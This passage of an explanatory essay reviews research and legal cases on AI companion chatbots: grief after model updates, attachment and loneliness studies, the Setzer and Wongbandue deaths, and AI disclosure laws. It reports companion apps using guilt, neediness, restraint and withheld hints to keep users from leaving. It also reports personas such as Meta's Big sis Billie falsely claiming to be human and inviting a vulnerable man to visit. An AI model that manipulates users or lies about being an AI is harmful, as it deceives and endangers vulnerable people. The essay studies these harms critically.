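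De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. There was no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update. Because users didn't choose when the change happened, these comparisons are good evidence that it caused the rise in negative posts.

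The posts are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that users' mental health deteriorated. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but that was only 0.65% of posts after the change. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds. The total number of posts also quadrupled, so different people may have been writing, and upset users have more reason to post than contented ones. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, and 40 of those posts linked the sadness to the complete loss of the companion. Others were sad about lesser changes or not clearly sad.

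To test causation more directly, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. They randomly assigned some to imagine that their companion had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, and others to imagine that it hadn't changed. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 after the cold update and 8 after no change. An option to restore the old companion lowered the average after the cold update to 39. In another experiment, an update that let the companion love hundreds of other users at once also raised expected mourning, although participants agreed that it made the app more capable.

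The researchers attribute these reactions to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. Random assignment means the imagined updates caused the difference in answers. But people often predict their own feelings badly, and someone asked to imagine that a companion now rejects them can easily guess which answer the researchers expect.

### Grief for a general-purpose assistant

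A newer study suggests that users can also grieve for a chatbot that wasn't marketed as a companion. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the study, which Julian De Freitas and his team published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The team compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's update and the August 2025 replacement of ChatGPT's model with GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering.

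| | Replika | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Posts about ChatGPT expressing sadness and anger over loss also rose, though not every negative post was about grief, since a new model's mistakes can also annoy people.

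The larger shift at Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships. It could also reflect how the companies made the changes. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika removed a paid feature without telling users. De Freitas acknowledges that the analysis measures language rather than clinical symptoms, and that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users.

User protests led OpenAI to bring back its old model, GPT-4o, for a time. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from a campaign to keep the model. Because the posts came from people who had joined the protest, they show how strongly some users felt but not how many felt that way.

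*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied how people in online companion communities make sense of such losses. Their reactions depended partly on how final the loss and how human the companion seemed to them. The researchers found no platform that had deliberately designed an ending. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) likewise lists the lack of natural endpoints and the risk of a product shutdown among potentially harmful traits, though it proposes hypotheses rather than testing them. A user of Maya might learn from an update that the relationship had changed overnight, without the warning a player gets when nearing a game's last level.

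### What companions reply to a goodbye

Some chatbot users say goodbye before closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. They let the company detect that a user is about to leave while the chatbot can still reply.

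The researchers tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. 200 times per app, they had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers checked each reply for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or ignoring the goodbye.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used any tactic. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

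A program sent the goodbyes that the abstract calls "real farewells", so the audit shows how the apps behaved rather than what happened to users. It also can't show that the companies intended the behaviour. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character that someone wrote as jealous will also be jealous when the user says goodbye. If a vampire in a role-play seizes the user's arm, that may be part of the story. De Freitas and colleagues rightly argue that companies have a financial reason to keep people talking, but advertising alone doesn't explain the pattern. Chai carried adverts and had the lowest rate of the five apps, while Replika carried none and had more than twice that rate.

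### How much longer people stayed

To measure the effect on behaviour, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion running on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. After that, they could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Example | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
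| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Something withheld | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Jessie grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
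| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics significantly increased both the time people spent chatting and the number of messages they sent. The experiment assigned replies at random, so it can show that the tactics caused these increases. It also measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. It is the most direct evidence that a companion persona can influence behaviour.

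The most effective reply led to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds. The headline increase of up to 14 times sounds larger than that because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. Some of the effect reflects ordinary conversation, since someone who hears that there is "one more thing" has to write back to find out what it is. The participants also hadn't decided to leave, because the researchers told them when to say goodbye and gave them the words.

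Still, many of the people who stayed were trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in 75% the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, including one participant who suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST" after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm. Nass's students were also polite to a computer, in their case one that praised itself.

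### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

Participants also rated how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after Jessie hinted at withholding something. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words for every tactic, but did not stay longer, which suggests short retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects.

Participants gave these ratings afterwards, so a second experiment provides better evidence. De Freitas and colleagues randomly gave 1,160 people either a neutral goodbye or the hint after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment almost unchanged, so people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more.

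The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. This makes attachment an unlikely explanation, because people rarely grow attached to a chatbot in five minutes. The study is also of limited use for comparing Maya with the innkeeper, because every participant talked to the same human-like companion. An innkeeper who mentions a secret as the merchant reaches the door might hold players just as well. The needy reply is a better test of social pull because it withholds no information, and it kept people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral one. Someone who has talked to Maya every night for a year might find the needy reply much harder to ignore, but these experiments can't show that.

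A company would have little commercial reason to avoid the most effective tactic, hinting at something withheld. Another 1,137 people each read one of the replies and imagined receiving it. The needy and restraining replies made people much more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The hint made them no more inclined to do either than a neutral reply did, even though they recognised it as more manipulative.

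### What users write and say

Researchers decide in advance what to ask in surveys and experiments. Conversations, forum posts and interviews can show what users do without being prompted, but not what caused it.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They separated 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance from 35 kinds of harm linked to the user's relationship with the chatbot, such as distress or loss of confidence. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and harm appeared in 10.5%.

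The first figure probably overstates how common overreliance is. Most of the total came from users sharing details of their private lives or treating the AI as a companion with experiences of its own. One user was counted for asking an AI about its "life as a spy", which a fictionalist would call make-believe. More worrying signs were rare. In five conversations, users wrote that they had no need to talk to other people, and in one, a user showed compulsive returning. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours, so a few users relied on their companions far more than the rest.

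Nguyen and colleagues left out 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a character's words needn't reflect the user's feelings. That is sensible, but it may hide one way people become absorbed. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* summarises a study of users who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. The most common type of addiction was escapist role-play, in which people became immersed in fictional worlds and sometimes preferred them to their own lives. These users struggled to quit even though the role-play was fictional.

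Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts by Replika users about mental health. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, they found signs of emotional dependence and suggested that it may develop more easily when a companion looks human, the relationship seems mutual, and the companion expresses intense needs and demands of its own. Companions that act needy when a user says goodbye make a similar appeal. Someone who believes that a companion needs them has a reason to return even when they don't feel like talking.

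An article in Scientific American appears to describe the same research. Many users praised Replika for making them feel less alone, and several called it better than real friends because it listened without judging. But in at least two cases, the chatbot agreed when users asked whether they should hurt or kill themselves. The company later said it had trained its models to respond more safely. The users' posts predate today's language models, and people who write about their mental health on a Replika forum aren't typical users.

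For *Beyond Human Bonds* (2026), Nikolajczyk, Maier, Prawitz and Dogruel interviewed 12 Replika users. The users' relationships with Replika developed in stages much like those between people, and became closer as the users disclosed more about themselves. But they valued Replika's support without expecting to give anything in return, so they weren't simply treating it as a person. Replika's memory lapses didn't seriously hinder the relationships, which fits the small effects of memory in Kirk and colleagues' trial. However, people who had quit Replika because it forgot them probably wouldn't have been interviewed.

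### Whether this is attachment

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that with AI, "the relationship metaphor is not just convenient but literal." Other psychologists disagree. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none of the evidence amounted to true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

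In attachment theory, a bond has four functions. A person wants to be near the other party, turns to them for comfort when upset, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and is distressed by separation. A child who plays happily in an unfamiliar room while a parent watches is using the parent as a secure base. Liking a chatbot, using it often or seeing it as human-like isn't enough to count as attachment.

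Some of the evidence on companions matches parts of the definition. Replika users in the first survey felt they could count on it when things went wrong, and Kirk and colleagues' trial found that relationship-seeking models increased sadness at the end of the week's conversations. But neither study tested whether the AI helped people face the rest of their lives with more confidence. If it did not, the bond might be closer to a parasocial relationship or to fondness for a favourite café.

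The records of the review's original searches were lost, its selection of studies isn't exhaustive, and it covers work only up to 2025. Its finding that 12 studies fail to demonstrate attachment doesn't show that users aren't attached, particularly if few of the studies measured all four functions.

Whether heavy use is an addiction is also unsettled. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that social chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, classed 16 of 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate.

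De Freitas's position is less extreme than the word "literal" suggests. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports that he calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, affirming and unlikely to reject anyone, but that he distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment. He expects trouble mainly when a companion becomes unreliable, such as after an abrupt update. The sceptics could agree with him on this, because losing Maya can badly upset a user whether or not the bond has all four functions.

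### Do companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells cites the team's earlier experiments, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. In one, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which about 90% were lonely and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the app. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that Replika helped, but it does show how lonely the people who choose such an app can be.

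This self-selection makes it hard to interpret the finding that companion users are often lonelier than other people. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of comparison groups. The Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The university presents this as some of the first causal evidence on long-term effects. Yet when the researchers interviewed 18 companion users, many said they had turned to the apps during loneliness, grief or a breakup. A breakup could lead someone both to download Replika and to write sadder posts for months, and a comparison group can rule this out only if its members were going through something similar.

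Loneliness and reliance on a companion app could also increase each other. A lonely person might find Maya comforting, spend evenings with Maya instead of calling a friend, and become lonelier. *Human 2.0*, a review of AI and wellbeing, describes a study that fits this account. Users told interviewers that AI friends relieved loneliness but could become addictive, and a later survey linked overreliance to loneliness and fear of being judged. These findings would fit equally well if loneliness made people rely on AI more but that reliance didn't make them lonelier.

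Randomised trials avoid self-selection, and those lasting three or four weeks found no clear average effect of Replika or of relationship-seeking models on loneliness or social health. The relief people feel after a conversation therefore doesn't seem to lead to a lasting benefit, but there is also no good evidence that a month of use makes the average person lonelier. However, few participants in these trials were as involved as the users who grieved for their companions in 2023.

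Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and participants saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

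Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some reported that without it they had asked other people for help. So an AI might increase loneliness even without a human-like persona, by removing reasons to talk to other people. However, participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have expected to feel better. A similar trial with companion users would test Maya's effect more directly, but the users most attached to their companions would probably be the least willing to take part.

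## Fictional personas taken as real

The randomised trials of companion chatbots were too small and too short to reveal much about the rare users who come to serious harm. Most of what we know about these users comes from lawsuits and journalism. In two well-documented cases, the user's behaviour changed even though the screen showed a notice that the persona was made up or generated by AI.

### Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys character

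Sewell Setzer III, a boy from Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He tried several characters, including a teacher and a therapist. By the summer he was talking almost daily to one based on Daenerys Targaryen, a princess in the television series *Game of Thrones*. According to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), he gave up basketball, started getting into trouble at school and told the character that he loved it. He died by suicide in February 2024.

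In the chats, Setzer often wrote under invented names such as Aegon and Daenero, and both sides narrated their actions as if in a story. The app displayed a notice that everything characters say is made up. Barron describes it as small type at the bottom of the screen, while Roose (2024), in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide*, places it above the chats. Either way, Setzer had many opportunities to read it over ten months.

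Other parts of the design also suggested a real person. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Her original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), describes an interface that copied ordinary messaging apps, with three dots that appeared while a character was "typing", and characters that stuttered or wrote "Uhm". Garcia also alleged that her son used the app's lifelike voices, but she inferred this from e-mails the company had sent him about the feature.

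Garcia's most serious allegation about the design was that many characters, when asked, insisted that they were real people. In August 2024, a tester working for her side opened an account as a 13-year-old and asked a character called "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor. It replied that it was a real person and not a bot. The test shows that the app could contradict its own notice, but it took place six months after Setzer's death and can't show that he ever received such a reply.

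A claim to be real also means different things from different characters. If Daenerys insists she is a princess, the character is only staying in role. A user looking for help has much more reason to take a therapist character's claim literally, and a notice that everything is made up fits badly with a character that seems meant to give advice.

### What Setzer believed

Garcia alleged that her son, Setzer, did not have the maturity to understand that Daenerys wasn't real, but Roose writes that Setzer knew no human was on the other side of the screen. Roose interviewed Garcia and drew on the chat logs and excerpts from Setzer's journal, so the two accounts rest on much of the same evidence.

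Setzer's journal can support either reading. Barron reports that he wrote about Daenerys as though the character were a real person. In one entry, according to the complaint, he wrote that he and Daenerys both got "really depressed" when they were apart. In another, quoted by Roose, he wrote that he liked staying in his room because he began to "detach from this 'reality'" and felt closer to Daenerys. The quotation marks he put around "reality" suggest that he could tell the real world from Daenerys's and preferred hers.

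He may have known that no human was writing the messages and still believed that the character had feelings. Similarly, most of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants rated a chatbot as conscious even though it was identified as a chatbot. A notice that everything a character says is made up would correct that belief only if the reader applied it to "I love you" as well as to what the character says about dragons.

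The fictional frame may also have hidden a warning sign. Barron reports that when Setzer wrote openly about suicide, a therapist character urged him to talk to his family or call a hotline. Roose quotes the Daenerys character also objecting, although Garcia alleged that it kept returning to the subject and once replied that his doubts were no reason to hold back. In late 2023, Setzer began writing about "coming home" to Daenerys, an ordinary phrase in a story about separated lovers, and the character urged him to come. He used the same words on the day he died, and the character again encouraged him.

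This problem was familiar to the engineers who had worked on Meena, an earlier Google chatbot whose lead engineers went on to found Character.AI. One former member of the team told Barron that it was easy to make the chatbot respond well to explicit talk of suicide, but that people in distress often speak indirectly. Role-play makes indirect language even harder to interpret. A fiction label can't help the model recognise when the user has stopped pretending, because it only guides how the user reads the character's words.

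### The court's answer to the video game comparison

Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, in October 2024. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the chatbots' output was speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. They compared the characters, including Daenerys, to non-player characters in video games.

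In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage, a US court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling contains no findings about what happened to Setzer. The court did address three questions about the design of AI characters.

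The court accepted that the company could invoke its users' speech rights but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point. US law protects video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue and the player's interaction with an invented world. The court found that the company had compared its characters to video games but had done little to explain how they were similar in those respects. It also doubted that a language model's choice of words expresses a human's choice. The court did not rule that AI characters differ from game characters, so a company with a better argument might still persuade another judge.

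The court then had to decide whether the app was a product, since Garcia's claims included product liability. Earlier courts had refused to treat the ideas in video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products. The court likewise did not allow claims about the ideas expressed in the chats, but it allowed claims about the app's design, including the human mannerisms, the lack of age checks and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content. This is close to the distinction between how an AI is presented and what it says, and on this reasoning a company could be liable for the presentation even if the law protects the words.

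On the third question, deception, Florida law required Garcia to allege that the deceptive design had harmed her son. The court held that she had done so by alleging that he thought the characters were real. Her lawyers therefore had a legal reason to say he believed this, and the company had a legal reason to dispute it. The court noted that she had never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed.

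*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the US free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis cursory and points out that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The parties settled on confidential terms before the trial, which the judge had set for November 2026, and the dispute never reached a higher court. No judge or jury decided whether the notice was an adequate warning, whether the design was defective or whether the app contributed to Setzer's death.

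Garcia's complaint also listed changes that she thought would make such products safer, including stopping characters from using "I" or telling personal anecdotes, making the chat window look less like a messaging app, removing filler sounds and lifelike voices, and making disclaimers more prominent. The experiments with truck drivers and relationship-seeking models provide stronger support for removing filler sounds and personal anecdotes than the labelling experiments do for more prominent disclaimers. All of that evidence comes from adults, and teenagers may respond differently.

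### Big sis Billie

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York who was actually an AI chatbot he had met on Facebook Messenger. A stroke in 2017 had left him less able to concentrate, and he had recently become confused and got lost in his neighbourhood. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, fearing that someone meant to rob him. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later.

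Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, an investigation for the news agency Reuters, reports that the woman was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The company had launched an earlier version in 2023 with the likeness of the celebrity Kendall Jenner and later replaced the picture. Wongbandue's whole conversation with the persona ran to only about a thousand words. The screen gave him conflicting information about what he was talking to:

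| What was on the screen | What it suggested |
| --- | --- |
| A notice at the top of the chat: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." | An AI, but the persona's first few messages pushed the notice out of view |
| The letters "AI" under the persona's name, in smaller type | An AI |
| A blue check mark beside the profile picture, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles | A person with a confirmed identity |
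| A stylised picture of a young, dark-haired woman | A person |
| A place in the same inbox as his family and friends | A person |
| Flirtatious messages with heart emojis | A person with feelings for him |
| Statements that it was real, with a street address and a door code | A person he could visit |

Unlike Setzer, Wongbandue wrote as himself. He first treated the persona as a sister and invited it to visit him. He also mentioned having had a stroke and being confused. The chatbot said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and suggested meeting in person. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him an address.

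Interface realism probably contributed to the mistake, but the chatbot also falsely denied being an AI when Wongbandue asked it directly. That makes the case very different from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where the AI label stayed in view throughout. Wongbandue's chat had a notice that scrolled away and a small "AI" label.

His daughter Julie recognised the persona as an AI as soon as she saw the messages, though the same screen had misled him. She thinks he would probably not have believed that a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't said it was real. That is plausible, since he kept asking whether it was. But his family's warnings hadn't stopped him. They couldn't tell him that his friend was a chatbot because they found out only after his fall. Nobody can know whether he would have stayed home if the chatbot had told him it was an AI.

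Meta's rules allowed the chatbot to behave this way. Horwitz obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say, which placed no restrictions on claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed passages that permitted romantic role-play with children. It declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or explain why its chatbots could claim to be human.

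Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried Big sis Billie and other Meta personas. They still suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real, and Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar. Wongbandue's garbled messages alone therefore don't explain the persona's behaviour. The AI Incident Database (2025), which catalogues reported harms from AI, lists only one report for the case, so the public account depends on Reuters and the transcripts the family shared with it.

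### How the labels failed

A label can fail because the user doesn't notice it, doesn't believe it, or believes it and is unaffected. Wongbandue may have missed the label, or read it and trusted the chatbot's denial instead. His repeated questions suggest he had doubts. If Roose is right, Setzer believed the label and became attached anyway.

These failures call for different remedies. Larger type or a repeated reminder, which some US states now require, could help someone who missed the notice. Someone who doubts the notice needs the chatbot to answer honestly when asked. Neither remedy would do much for a user who loves a character they know is fictional. Similarly, labeling printed stories as fiction didn't make readers like the characters less.

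One failure refutes the claim that a label always protects people, but it doesn't show how often labels fail. By November 2024, people had downloaded Character.AI's app more than 10 million times, and most of them presumably came to no serious harm. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) reports that hundreds of people have contacted Meetali Jain, a lawyer in Garcia's case, blaming AI chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency. That number can't be turned into a rate, because these people chose to contact a lawyer known for such cases, and other families may never learn that a relative was using a chatbot.

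The cause of a single death is also hard to establish. Garcia alleged that her son's mental health declined soon after he downloaded the app. The app may have harmed him, or he may have turned to it as his mood was getting worse for other reasons. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder in late 2023. *Chatting with Fictional Characters Generated by AI* (2025), a case study from Virginia Tech, describes his bond with Daenerys as parasocial and argues that AI is often a way of coping with loneliness, but an app can harm someone who uses it to cope.

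Even if the app did contribute to Setzer's death, its realism may not have been the reason. The Daenerys character was also romantic, sexual, available at any hour and willing to go along with whatever he imagined. We don't know what would have happened if he had talked to the same character in a game's text box, without the typing dots. His case is better evidence that an obviously fictional identity doesn't prevent attachment. Wongbandue's case is stronger evidence about realism, because he set out to meet a woman he thought existed. But he was cognitively impaired and the chatbot's denials may also have influenced him, so we can't tell how much the picture, the check mark and the inbox mattered.

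### From open-ended chat to Stories

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November and limit their daily chat time until then. It then offered them Stories, a format in which users choose the characters, the premise and the turns of the plot. For teenagers, Stories replaced a format like the Maya example with one closer to the innkeeper example.

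The change implies that the main danger is open-ended conversation rather than human-like characters. A character in a story can still have a name, a face and a dramatic past. But a teenager choosing what happens next in a plot has less chance to describe a bad day at school, or to be told at midnight that the character has missed them. Stories also don't depend on a teenager remembering a notice, which is an advantage if Setzer knew that Daenerys was fictional.

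A fall in teenagers' use of the app would not show whether the change reduced harm. Some teenagers will have given a false age, and others will have moved to apps with fewer restrictions. According to Barron, an investor in Character.AI claimed in 2023 that its users averaged two hours a day on the platform, and people who lose a habit of that size are likely to look for a substitute. Losing access could also hurt teenagers, as it hurt Replika's users, although Character.AI's teenagers had about a month's notice.

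A better test would compare users just under 18 with those just over 18, since the two groups are similar in most respects but only the older one kept open-ended chat. Researchers would need to follow both groups across all the apps they used and measure their wellbeing as well as their screen time. Without that comparison, the decision mainly shows what a company facing lawsuits and public pressure considered prudent.

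### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On December 2 the company announced the results of its asset auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney, which had made the opening bid, won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in March 2023.

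The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. The company expects to complete both deals around the end of the year. Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner, so they should avoid the sudden loss that Replika's users experienced, at least at first.

Teenagers' accounts and data will not pass to the buyer. The announcement doesn't explain what will happen to the young people who moved from chat to Stories, or whether the new owner will admit users under 18. If the company deletes the teenagers' records, researchers may lose the best chance to find out whether moving to Stories helped them.

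## Reminders, disclosure laws and product limits

Legislators have mostly responded to cases like these by requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The European Union, California, New York and China all have such a rule. In experiments, these notices have usually done little to make an AI less persuasive, particularly when people already knew they were talking to one. Some newer rules also restrict what a chatbot persona may do, or which personas a child may talk to. The evidence for these restrictions is stronger in some cases, but almost all of it comes from adults.

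### What the rules require

| Rule | Stated identity | Repeated reminders | Design features | Minors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (since August 2, 2026) | Users must learn that it is an AI, unless this is obvious | Not in Article 50, but official guidelines expect them for AI companions | No limits in Article 50 | Notices that children can understand |
| California, SB 243 (since January 1, 2026) | A notice if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Every three hours, for known minors | No limits on human-like design | Disclosure in every case; limits on sexual content |
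| New York, companion law (since November 5, 2025) | A notice at the start, required at most once a day | Every three hours, for all users | No limits on human-like design | Same notices as adults |
| New York, S9051B (from January 1, 2027) | No pretending to be human | None reported | Twelve banned categories of "unsafe" features | Covers minors and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked |
| China, interim measures (since July 15, 2026) | A notice to all users | Time spent, every two hours; AI origin, on signs of dependence | No obstructing users who want to leave; no aiming at dependence | No virtual partners or relatives |

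The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how companies can comply with Article 50. They aren't binding, but they are much more specific than the Act. Disclosing AI use in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough, but one prominent notice usually is. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may become attached, as with AI companions, or are easily misled, as with financial advice. Maya's conversation about the loan would meet both conditions. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks what it is, which Big sis Billie did not do.

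The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Maya's present profile, which leaves open whether Maya is a person, would probably trigger this notice. If the company made it plain that Maya was an AI, it would not have to show adults anything more. The three-hour reminder, which also suggests taking a break, is required only for users the company knows to be minors.

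New York's companion law requires the same reminders for adults and children. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a clear spoken or written notice that the user is not communicating with a human. According to LexBlog, this law and SB 243 are both in effect.

China's rules cover only services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service or work assistants. Article 18 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) applies the two-hour reminder to all users. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, instead presents both reminders as applying to users who show signs of dependence.

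The penalties differ too. Californians injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's companion law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The highest fine in China's measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would cost a large company far more.

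### Exemptions for game characters

The EU and California both make exceptions that could cover the innkeeper, but for different reasons. The European Commission's guidelines exempt AI characters in a single-player game if it is obvious to every user, including vulnerable ones, that no other people can be playing. This exemption concerns disclosure that a character is an AI, so an exempt innkeeper could still discuss the player's real brother.

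California's SB 243 exempts a video game bot only if its replies are limited to the game and it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on anything unrelated to the game. A language-model innkeeper that gives advice on real loans would not qualify. This exemption is closer to the limit on topics that most game characters have, although that limit is still untested.

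New York's new law seems to have no exemption for games. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post based on the bill's text, lists three exempt purposes: customer service; help with efficiency, research or technical matters; and internal business use. The first two are exempt only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on how the law applies to any particular product, so it is unclear whether the law covers the innkeeper.

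### The case for reminders

New York legislator Alex Bores defends the three-hour reminder in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He accepts that users know a companion is an AI, but argues that they start treating it as a human anyway and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

If disbelief takes effort, as Reeves and Nass thought, a reminder that a chatbot is not human might prompt that effort even in someone who already knows it. This is a better argument for reminders than the claim that users need the information. In a study by Anthis and colleagues, disclaimers also made American raters like and trust chatbots less, but those raters were bystanders, and a disclaimer may not weaken a bond that a user has already formed.

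Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of Replika users' posts about mental health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue against mandatory reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius calls it a mistake to assume that reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to.

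The researchers also think reminders could do harm. Someone who talks to Maya because they have nobody else to talk to might find it painful to be reminded every three hours that Maya isn't a person. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports that the researchers expect less harm in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. That message is a reason for caution, but it can't show what effect a reminder would have had.

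Their other concern is privacy. According to a summary by WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, people reminded that they are talking to a machine may confide more, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer. The experiments on identity disclosure weakly suggest the opposite, since people wrote less to a partner they were told was an AI. But those experiments compared partners described as AI with partners described as human. A reminder might affect someone who already knows Maya is an AI differently, for example by making them less afraid of being judged.

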